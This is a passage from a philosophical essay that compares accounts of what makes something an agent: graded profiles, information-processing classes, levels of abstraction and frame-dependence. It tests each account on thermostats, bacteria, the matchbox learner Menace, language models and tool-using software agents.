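Dung defends his account on the grounds that it is useful. He thinks a theory of agency should be neutral about where a system came from and allow agents to be made of different materials. The concept of agency should serve a purpose that the concepts of intelligence and sentience don't already serve, and stay reasonably close to how scientists, philosophers and other people use the word. The theory should also give definite answers in most cases and be informative about how agents differ.

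The account does best on the last of these. Dung complains that a theory which counts nearly every animal and AI system as an agent, without recognizing degrees, can't explain any differences between them. This resembles the objection that inclusive theories lose the contrast between people and thermostats. A profile restores that contrast by describing what people do that thermostats don't.

Staying neutral about a system's origins is harder, because Dung counts planning only if the system learned it. A chess program that searches ahead by rules its programmers wrote compares the outcomes of its moves, so it seems to reach the higher level of goal-directedness. But its search does not count as planning, however many moves ahead it looks.

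Dung leaves open whether these virtues are evidence that the account is true or only reasons to use it. If they are only reasons to use it, someone who denies that thermostats have any agency may be using a less convenient vocabulary but isn't mistaken.

### Profiles of four systems

Dung doesn't give a complete profile for any of the following systems. In the table, "D" marks scores that follow directly from what he writes about a system, and the rest are inferred from his definitions. The software agent is a program built around a language model. It can read files, run code and send messages, and it continues until it judges its task finished.

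| Dimension | Thermostat | Bacterium | Language model that only answers prompts | Tool-using software agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | Minimal (D) | Minimal (D) | Minimal, perhaps higher |
| Autonomy | Minimal | Minimal (D) | None (D) | Minimal, if it can start on a schedule |
| Efficacy | High, if taken literally | At least minimal (D) | None (D) | Low on files; higher if it controls machinery |
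| Planning | None | None | Minimal, if it learned from later rewards | Minimal or higher |
| Intentionality | None | None | Unclear | Unclear |

A thermostat is minimally goal-directed because it keeps the room near 65°F even when someone opens a window. It also seems minimally autonomous, since it starts the furnace at 3 a.m. while everyone is asleep. Together with its furnace, it warms a physical room without help or monitoring, which fits Dung's description of high efficacy. He may not have intended this, but his definition of efficacy measures how independently a system acts rather than how much it can do.

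Dung says that even minimal planning and intentionality need some intelligence, which bacteria seem to lack. This suggests that the bacterium has neither, which makes its profile almost the same as the thermostat's, so Dung's five dimensions don't separate the two. This is awkward for an inclusive theory meant to count the bacterium, but not the thermostat, as an agent. A defender could divide minimal goal-directedness into finer grades, since the bacterium may cope with more kinds of disturbance than the thermostat, or add a dimension for self-maintenance.

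The software agent's scores depend on how people set it up. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* lists a "prompt, task, or scheduled trigger" as what can start such a program. A program that runs every morning without being asked meets Dung's condition for minimal autonomy at least as well as the thermostat, while one that waits for approval before every step hardly differs from a model that answers prompts. A program that tests some code, finds an error and tries another approach is probably doing some planning, provided it learned to do this and isn't following a fixed script.

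Neither language-model column has a definite score for intentionality. A model can write out reasons, criticize them and change its answer, but Dung requires that the reasons be the system's own and that the system be able to reflect on them. Written reasoning is some evidence of this. He suggests combining it with tests of self-monitoring and methods for tracking what the system represents internally.

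### Is the thermostat really ahead of the language model?

The thermostat scores higher than a language model on autonomy and efficacy. It runs the heating all night, while the model does nothing until someone writes to it and can affect the world only through people who read its answers. This result is informative in one way, because Dung's account separates this kind of independence from knowledge and skill, such as the model's ability to explain how thermostats work, while a single scale might combine them. He also thinks the separation matters for safety, because people can more easily limit a system that needs their help to start or to act.

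But a cooling room triggers the thermostat much as a prompt triggers the model. Suppose a short program sends the model a temperature reading every minute, asks whether the heating should be on and carries out the answer. The model then appears to have as much autonomy and efficacy as the thermostat, though nothing inside it has changed.

Dung can reply that the scores belong to the whole arrangement, and that the new arrangement does act without people. He similarly treats the lost connection to the world in locked-in syndrome as a loss of agency. Kagan and colleagues would probably disagree. They distinguish the capacity to act from its expression, and argue that a brain's capacity for agency isn't reduced when its body can't carry out what it intends. Similarly, the best poker player at a table may lose because of bad cards. On this view, efficacy measures a system's opportunities more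 than its agency.

Part of the thermostat's lead also comes from how Dung defines autonomy. His higher level requires learning as well as the ability to start one's own behaviour, so if a model has learned a great deal but can't start by itself, its learning doesn't count. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* treats autonomy and learning as separate dimensions, so the thermostat could be ahead on autonomy while the model was ahead on learning.

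On Dung's dimensions, a thermostat can even have higher agency than a language model. He says that one system has higher agency than another if it scores at least as highly on every dimension and more highly on at least one. A model trained only to predict text has not learned to plan in Butlin's sense, because its predictions didn't affect its later inputs during training. If the model also has no beliefs in Dung's sense, the thermostat scores the same on three dimensions and higher on the other two, so the thermostat has higher agency by Dung's rule.

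That result looks like a flaw, and it arises because "minimal goal-directedness" covers both keeping one room warm and continuing almost any text. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, avoid it by scoring systems on goal complexity and generality, as well as autonomy and efficacy. They rate ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, above AlphaGo on goal complexity and generality, since AlphaGo has one goal in one game. A thermostat would presumably do no better than AlphaGo. The difference in independence is therefore worth knowing, but the overall ranking shows that Dung's levels are too coarse.

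### Which dimensions, and how many?

There is no agreed list of the dimensions of agency. Crook combines properties from several disciplines into eight dimensions, which include flexibility, embodiment and how well a system's parts work together. In an online essay, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose a different set of eight. Four concern how a system adapts, and the others are the range of actions it can choose from, its influence, how consistently it pursues a goal, and self-preservation. Influence here means how much a system affects, so a language model with millions of users has more of it than one that only its developers use. A thermostat that scores higher than the model on Dung's efficacy would score far lower on influence.

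MacDermott and colleagues write that a human is more agentic than a fish, and a fish more agentic than a thermostat. This ranking doesn't follow from applying Dung's rule to their dimensions, though it sounds right. MacDermott and colleagues also say that AlphaGo pursues its goal more consistently than humans do. A thermostat that has aimed for 65°F all winter may also be more consistent than a human. If so, neither is ahead on every dimension, and ranking the human higher requires deciding that the other dimensions matter more.

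Systems become harder to rank as the list of dimensions gets longer. Suppose that scores on different dimensions were unrelated and that two systems never tied. With five dimensions, the chance that one of two systems would score higher on all of them is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. With eight dimensions, it is 1 in 128. In reality, scores are related and ties are common, so profiles can rank more pairs than this. Still, each added dimension makes the profiles more informative but can also make two systems incomparable.

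Weighting the scores and adding them up would turn the profile back into a single scale. *Active Inference* (2026) warns that even ranking AI systems by "levels" of autonomy oversimplifies, since autonomy itself has several dimensions. *A Matter of Time* (2026) accepts that some systems cannot be ranked against each other. It argues that, especially in engineered systems, conditions such as self-maintenance and anticipation can be present without one another. It also argues that the threshold for agency cannot be located by counting such conditions or finding a point on one scale.

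That is probably the right attitude to rankings, but it limits which comparisons grading can settle. On Dung's account, it is easy to defend the claim that a thermostat has much less agency than a person, because the person has at least as much of every kind of agency, apart from unusual cases such as locked-in syndrome. But whether a thermostat has less agency than a language model may have no answer until someone specifies which kind of agency they mean.

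### Where the scale begins

An account that describes agency as a profile across several dimensions needs a minimum for counting as an agent, just as a single scale does. Dung's minimum is minimal goal-directedness. The marble in a bowl is again a problem here, because it also seems to maintain a state. Dung can say that attributing a goal to the marble adds nothing to the physical explanation, but an engineer could likewise say that attributing a goal to a thermostat adds nothing to its switching rule. Bennett, who also made goal attribution a matter of degree, noted that some things can be too low on the scale to qualify, but one still has to decide which.

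*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agency as a system making a difference to what happens outside it, and measures this by empowerment, the amount of information that a choice of actions can carry into the future. If only one action is available, empowerment is exactly zero, however much the system moves or changes. The paper checks this in a small simulated system, where empowerment with a single action is zero over one, two and three steps.

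The falling stone scores zero because it has no alternative action. The thermostat can turn the heater on or off, so it scores above zero, up to one bit for a single choice. But a switch that turned the heater on and off at random would have the same two actions available. Empowerment measures what a system could bring about, not whether it is aiming at anything, so it gives a clear zero point for control but not for pursuing a goal.

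### A hierarchy of information processing

Kagan and colleagues propose a higher threshold. They sort systems into three classes by what they do to information. I is the input, R is the output, and both may vary over time:

- Class I: R = gain × I + noise. The output depends only on the present input. The gain may drift, but not because of the input.
- Class II: R = T(I) + noise. T is a fixed way of transforming the input, which may use a stored memory of earlier inputs.
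- Class III: R = T(I) + noise, and after each output the system updates T by a rule, new T = G(old T, R). What the system has just done changes how it will respond next time.

They hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though not every Class III system has to be one. This view ranks systems by class but also sets a threshold for agency, so the lower classes don't differ in how much agency they have.

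They illustrate the classes with three simulated electronic devices. When the input rises and falls smoothly, the output of what they call a thermostatic switch stays on two fixed lines. Because a memristor's resistance depends on the electricity that has already passed through it, its output traces a closed loop. The loop stays in the same place, so the memristor's rule isn't changing. The third device is a memristor that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity, and its loop drifts. Measurements of sensitivity and timing also stay steady for the first two devices, once the memristor has settled, but keep changing for the adaptive one.

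Kagan and colleagues' treatment of the thermostat is confused. Their simulated switch turns on and off on a timer, regardless of its input, so it doesn't regulate anything. They also list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although these are usually two names for the same thing. A thermostat with a switching band belongs in Class II by their own test, because it has a small memory, so a graph of its output against the temperature forms a loop. The mistake doesn't affect their conclusion, because a plain thermostat isn't in Class III either way.

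The boundary between Classes II and III is less secure. One can redescribe any Class III system as a Class II system with more memory by treating T as part of that memory and G as the fixed rule. The adaptive memristor, for example, follows the same equations throughout, and counts as changing its rule only because Kagan and colleagues treat its sensitivity as a setting rather than another stored state. The same problem arose in Kenton and colleagues' test, where it was hard to distinguish a policy from whatever changes it.

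Simple devices can also meet the condition. Suppose a thermostat detects that the room overshoots its target temperature after the furnace stops, and turns the furnace off slightly earlier next time. Its own output has changed its rule, so it seems to be in Class III. A bacterium is probably in Class III too, since it adjusts the sensitivity of its receptors in response to recent chemical concentrations. The hierarchy doesn't determine which of the two, if either, is an agent.

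### Questions that need a yes or a no

A court may have to decide whether a program was acting on its owner's behalf when it ordered 500 chairs, and the court can't enforce the contract in proportion to the program's agency score. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) makes a related criticism of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles, which it says show how a system's capacities combine but leave open which type of agency the system has, such as moral or legal.

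People often set a cutoff on a matter of degree when they need a yes or no answer. Drunkenness comes in degrees, but the law can set an alcohol limit for drivers. A court could similarly require a certain level of planning before it treated a program as able to make an agreement. It would base that level on the purpose of contract law, just as the alcohol limit is based on what is known about accidents. Another purpose might need a different level or a different dimension of agency.

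The argument against inclusive theories also makes a yes-or-no claim, that thermostats aren't agents. Under Dung's rule, a minimally goal-directed thermostat is an agent, so someone applying his account here accepts that result and adds that the thermostat scores very low on planning and intentionality. The low scores help explain why the result sounds absurd, since people who hear the word "agent" probably think of a profile like their own, but they don't change the result. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* avoids it by testing for a minimum before drawing up a profile. The thermostat fails that test, although it gets partial credit for feedback. This approach adds a scale above a stricter criterion, and the criterion has to be defended like any other.

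Grading agency also weakens the case against the standard conception. If a defender of an inclusive theory says that a bacterium has a small amount of agency, a supporter of the standard conception can agree that it does something simpler than acting for reasons, and add that the standard conception was only ever about intentionality. To show that the standard conception is wrong about agency itself, the defender needs to explain why even the lowest scores on the other dimensions are enough to make something an agent.

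## Making agency relative to a description

People sometimes disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent because one person means the wall unit and another includes the furnace. Some writers think every question about agency is like this, and that a system is or isn't an agent only under a particular description.

### Levels of abstraction

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) developed an influential version of this view, in which something is an agent only at a level of abstraction. They argued that programs, animals and organizations can be moral agents without free will, mental states or responsibility, so they needed an account of agents that doesn't mention minds.

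*Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), a research report by the same two authors, defines a level of abstraction as a finite set of one or more observables. An observable is a variable with a definite set of possible values and a statement of what it represents. The colour of a traffic light in Rome, for example, can be red, amber or green, but in Oxford it needs a fourth value, because red and amber sometimes light up together. A wine taster's level of abstraction includes acidity and colour, while a buyer's includes price and supplier. Each level suits its purpose, and neither can replace the other.

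A system is an agent at a given level if, judging only by the observables at that level, it has three properties:

- It is interactive, which means that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- It is autonomous, which means that it can change its state without a stimulus.
- It is adaptable, which means that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Someone who watches a rock for ten seconds from ten metres away sees no interaction. Over a longer period, the rock erodes, absorbs heat by day and gives it off at night, so at that level of description it is interactive.

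### A machine made of matchboxes

The computer scientist Donald Michie built Menace, a machine that learned to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it can face, and each box holds beads whose colours stand for the possible moves. An operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads used in that game. If the game is a draw, the operator returns each bead with one more of the same colour, and if Menace wins, with three more.

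Suppose a box holds four beads for the corner and four for the centre, so Menace plays the corner half the time. If it plays the corner and wins, the box holds seven corner beads, and the chance of playing there rises to 7/11, or 64%. If it loses, the chance falls to 3/7, or 43%.

Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and make choices that the opponent's moves don't determine. It looks interactive and autonomous, but there is no evidence that it can adapt. Over a whole tournament, Menace plays differently as it learns, so it is adaptable too and counts as an agent. Someone who can also see inside the boxes finds that the operator always follows the same rule for drawing a bead and then adding or removing beads. At this level Menace isn't adaptable, so it isn't an agent.

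Floridi and Sanders likewise count learning software in general as an agent at a level that leaves out the program's code, but not at a level that includes it. They connect the first level with commercial software, whose users can't see the code, and the second with open-source software, whose users can.

One odd consequence for responsibility is that a company could make its program an agent, as far as its customers are concerned, by keeping the code secret. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show how human moral agents differ from computers, and asks whether a program that rewrites itself could ever free its designer from responsibility. The method is compatible with quite different views about machines because it doesn't settle which level matters.

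### Hiding the temperature

Under this method, even a plain thermostat can count as an agent. At a level with two observables, the dial setting and whether the heater is on, the thermostat is interactive because the heater comes on when someone turns the dial up. It also looks autonomous, because the heater goes on and off while nobody touches the dial. In the house from the earlier example, the heater is on for 13 minutes and off for 40. After someone opens a window, it is on for 40 and off for 13, although the dial hasn't moved. At this level the thermostat seems to have changed its own rule, which makes it adaptable.

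If the observer adds the room temperature to her observables, the thermostat now counts as only interactive, because the heater is just responding to the temperature, and by the same rule as before.

Floridi and Sanders describe a pendulum that gains properties in a similar way. If an observer leaves out gravity and air resistance, the pendulum seems to swing by itself, so it is autonomous. They say it becomes adaptive when she includes air resistance, and interactive when she also includes the whistling sound it makes in the air. At that level the pendulum seems to be an agent, though they don't draw this conclusion.

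Their example of "files-chess" shows why this happens. Someone who can see only which column each chess piece is in can't tell why some moves capture a piece and others don't. The game looks almost random to her, though the players follow strict rules. Leaving out observables can make an ordinary response look spontaneous, so autonomy at a level may reflect the observer's missing information as much as what the system does.

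### What is "up to" an agent

Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, makes the more general complaint that the account is too broad. She quotes a passage in which Floridi and Sanders describe an agent as a system that initiates a change in its environment, produces an effect on it or exerts power over it. They concede that this description doesn't distinguish a human being from an earthquake. Van Lier objects that "agent" then means little more than "cause" or "force", and that any useful distinction has to come from an added adjective, such as "rational" or "moral".

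This is a little unfair, because the passage is only their starting point. They agree that earthquakes hardly count as agents, and they add the three properties to narrow the description. But the pendulum example suggests that the properties don't narrow it enough. Even a geological fault might have all three at a level of description that leaves out the stress underground. It can slip when engineers fill a reservoir above it, it slips at other times for no visible reason, and each slip changes how easily it will slip again.

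Following Steward, van Lier proposes that an agent is something that things can be "up to". To make this idea easier to apply, she borrows the phrase "indeterminate determinability" from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. For example, people who know a man well can roughly predict what he will do, because he has a style of behaving, but he can always depart from it. The kind of system an agent is, its personal history and its environment limit its options, and the agent settles what happens within those limits.

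A plain thermostat isn't an agent by this standard, since it never departs from its rule. Van Lier finds it harder to classify a self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system proposes hypotheses, designs experiments and has a robot carry them out. The laboratory is autonomous compared with a machine that repeats one experiment, but it works in a narrow field and often follows a predetermined method, so it may just be automation at a higher level. She also leaves open whether language models are agents. They choose words partly at random, using calculated probabilities, which seems to fit Husserl's phrase, but she asks whether a model can choose not to answer.

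The proposal is narrower, but it may still include some thermostats. Suppose a thermostat has learned its owner's schedule and waits a random number of minutes before it acts. It has a style, a history and small departures from its usual behaviour. Van Lier says an agent's behaviour isn't simply random, because its nature, history and surroundings limit its options, but this thermostat's nature, history and surroundings limit its options too.

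She also does not claim that anything is truly up to a system, since it is enough for her that something appears to be. But a thermostat appears to decide for itself when to heat the room if the observer cannot see the temperature, so her account needs a rule about what the observer should consider.

### Boundary, source, goal and adaptivity

Abel and colleagues argue that such choices are unavoidable. They define agency roughly as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and divide it into four properties. They call the choices that make up a frame arbitrary, and each choice determines whether a system has one of these properties.

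The system must have a boundary. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holds a stick, which one may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, a learning program's boundary could include its whole neural network and its random number generator, or just the network's last few layers. The choice matters in practice because the best policy for the agent can depend on it.

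An agent must also be the source of its own action. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball doesn't. "Agency Is Frame-Dependent" argues that whether a system meets it depends on which variables we choose to describe the system. As support, it cites Kenton and colleagues' causal test, which can find an agent with one set of variables and none with another.

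The system must also have a goal, but McGregor and colleagues proved that every behaviour fits some goal. An observer can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of doing so, or that a rock's goal is to convince everyone who sees it that it is a rock. Even a goal that gives every outcome a value of zero fits any behaviour, because every choice is then equally good. To separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for useful explanations.

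Finally, the system must be adaptive. A policy that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule that maps inputs to outputs has to change.

They apply only some of this to the thermostat and the rolling rock. The table fills in the rest by following their arguments.

| Choice | Thermostat passes if | Thermostat fails if | Rock passes if | Rock fails if |
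|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The boundary encloses the sensor, switch and furnace | The observer treats these as parts of the house | The observer treats the rock as one thing | She treats it as part of the hillside |
| Source of action | The chosen variables start with the switch | They include the temperature that triggers it | They start with the rock already rolling | They include the push that started it |
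| Goal | A goal need only help a householder predict the heating | It must predict better than the switching rule | Any goal that fits will do | It must add something to the physics |
| Adaptivity | Any change of output counts | The switching rule itself must change | Swerving at a bump counts | The laws of its motion must change |

The table shows that people can reach either verdict about either system, depending on the choices they make, but this doesn't make those choices arbitrary or equally good. For example, hardly anyone would accept a principle that counts every goal that fits as a real goal, because it would imply that a rock has the goal of being recognized.

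The four choices also differ in kind. Choosing a boundary mostly settles which object we are talking about. A car weighs more with its passengers than without them, but this doesn't make weight relative to an observer. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may differ from the other choices in this way, and say that their argument doesn't depend on it alone. The choice about adaptivity looks more like a choice of definition. Two people may agree that the thermostat's outputs change and its rule doesn't, and disagree only about whether to call that "adaptive".

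### The comparison with motion

The phrase "reference frame" comes from physics. A passenger walking forward on a train that is moving at 60 mph might be moving at 3 mph relative to the train and 63 mph relative to the platform. Both figures are equally correct, but that doesn't make speed a matter of opinion.

One reason is that there is a rule for converting between frames. At everyday speeds:

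velocity in the new frame = velocity in the old frame − velocity of the new frame relative to the old one

Someone driving beside the train at 40 mph can therefore work out that the passenger is moving at 23 mph relative to her car. Observers in every frame also agree about some facts, such as whether the passenger bumps into the ticket inspector. And some frames, called inertial frames, are special in physics because an object in them keeps a constant velocity unless a force acts on it. A spinning roundabout isn't an inertial frame, because a ball rolled across it seems to curve, to someone riding on it, although nothing is pushing the ball sideways.

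Floridi and Sanders link levels of abstraction into what they call a gradient, by stating which values at one level go with which values at another. Any constraint that holds at the more abstract level must also hold at the more detailed one. Someone who knows a traffic light's wavelength, for example, can work out its colour, but the colour gives her only a range of wavelengths. Similarly, someone who knows what is in every matchbox can work out how Menace will seem to play over a tournament, and therefore that it counts as an agent at that level, but someone who has seen only the tournament can't work out exactly what the boxes contain.

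This is an advantage of Floridi and Sanders's account, because it makes "Menace is an agent at the tournament level" an objective claim. It also answers part of Kagan and colleagues' complaint that frame-dependence turns agency into a property of the observer's perspective. The passenger's speed relative to the platform doesn't depend on whether anyone is standing on it. Similarly, Floridi and Sanders separate levels from the people who use them, and note that a thermometer may have its level built into its hardware.

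But nobody has supplied an equivalent of the inertial frames. Floridi and Sanders deny that "anything goes" and say that one can rank levels by how well they fit with other levels, how fully they use the same data, and how well they support explanation and prediction. These standards count against the level that leaves out the temperature, because adding it lets one predict the heater much better.

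But the same standards may count against nearly every level at which something is an agent. Seeing inside the matchboxes also improves the predictions, and at that level Menace isn't adaptable. For the same reason, a complete description of a person's brain might make her look unadaptable too. Floridi and Sanders could reply that the best level depends on what one wants to explain, and that an opponent who wants to beat Menace doesn't need a list of beads. That is reasonable, but then whether Menace is an agent depends on one's purpose, and people have different purposes. Floridi and Sanders leave open why some levels, such as everyday psychology, seem "privileged".

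Abel and colleagues also leave the choice of frames open. They suggest that one might develop Dennett's intentional stance into a principle for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. This would exclude describing a rock as wanting recognition. For the thermostat, we would again have to compare the goal with the switching rule, and the result would depend on how much weight the observer gave each description beforehand.

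### Which frames are admissible?

If every frame is admissible, the rock is an agent in some frame, and so is everything else. An adult human also isn't an agent in some frames, such as one where adapting means changing the laws that govern one's brain. "Agent" then no longer separates people from rocks, which was the critics' original complaint about inclusive theories.

If only some frames are admissible, a critic who denies that a thermostat is an agent can say that no admissible frame makes it one. A defender then has to argue, for example, that changing one's outputs is a good enough standard of adaptivity, so the two are again disputing the criteria of agency, in different terms.

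One could try to avoid this by counting something as an agent only if it is one in every admissible frame. The thermostat would then fail if any admissible frame required its rule to change. But a human would also fail if the complete description of her brain were an admissible frame. Requiring only one admissible frame has the opposite problem, since a single permissive frame would make the thermostat an agent.

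Making agency relative to a description helps with some disagreements, because it explains how one person can call the heating system active and another can call the wall unit passive without contradicting each other. It may also help engineers, who can state which boundary and variables they are using. But it doesn't answer Searle's objection, which is not about where to draw the boundary.

### Boundaries and goals that nobody chose

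A realist about agency can draw a different conclusion from the comparison with motion, because some facts about rotation don't depend on the frame used to describe it. When someone spins a bucket of water, the surface of the water becomes hollow in the middle. An observer who rides on the rim, and so treats the bucket as stationary, sees the same hollow. The realist thinks that some boundaries and goals likewise don't depend on how one describes the system.

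The best example is again the bacterium, which builds its own membrane and needs energy whatever frame an observer chooses. Abel and colleagues' examples of movable boundaries, a person with a stick and the layers of a neural network, don't include a system that makes its own boundary. An observer may say the bacterium's goal is to stay near the bottom of the dish, but it will still die there if it has nothing to eat.

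The realist can also extend Barandiaran and colleagues' argument about an endless series of observers to cover whole frames as well as boundaries. The extended argument is a problem for anyone who thinks frames exist only when someone adopts them. It is less of a problem for Floridi and Sanders, since on their view a set of variables can exist without anyone choosing it.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* looks for a realist account of the source of action. It considers agent determinism, the view that the agent itself determines what it does, more promising than the intentional stance, because agent determinism is meant to explain how an action begins. If that explanation worked, the choice of variables would affect only whether an observer noticed the source.

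Some living things have no obvious boundary. A lichen is a fungus with algae or certain bacteria living inside it, and biologists can reasonably treat it as one organism or several. The realist can accept this, because she claims only that some boundaries are fixed. It is harder for her to explain why the fixed boundaries should decide what counts as an agent. If she admits only frames that use a system's own boundary and needs, she will again exclude the chess program. Someone who thinks that choosing good moves is enough for agency will reject that restriction, even though they agree with her about every fact about the program.
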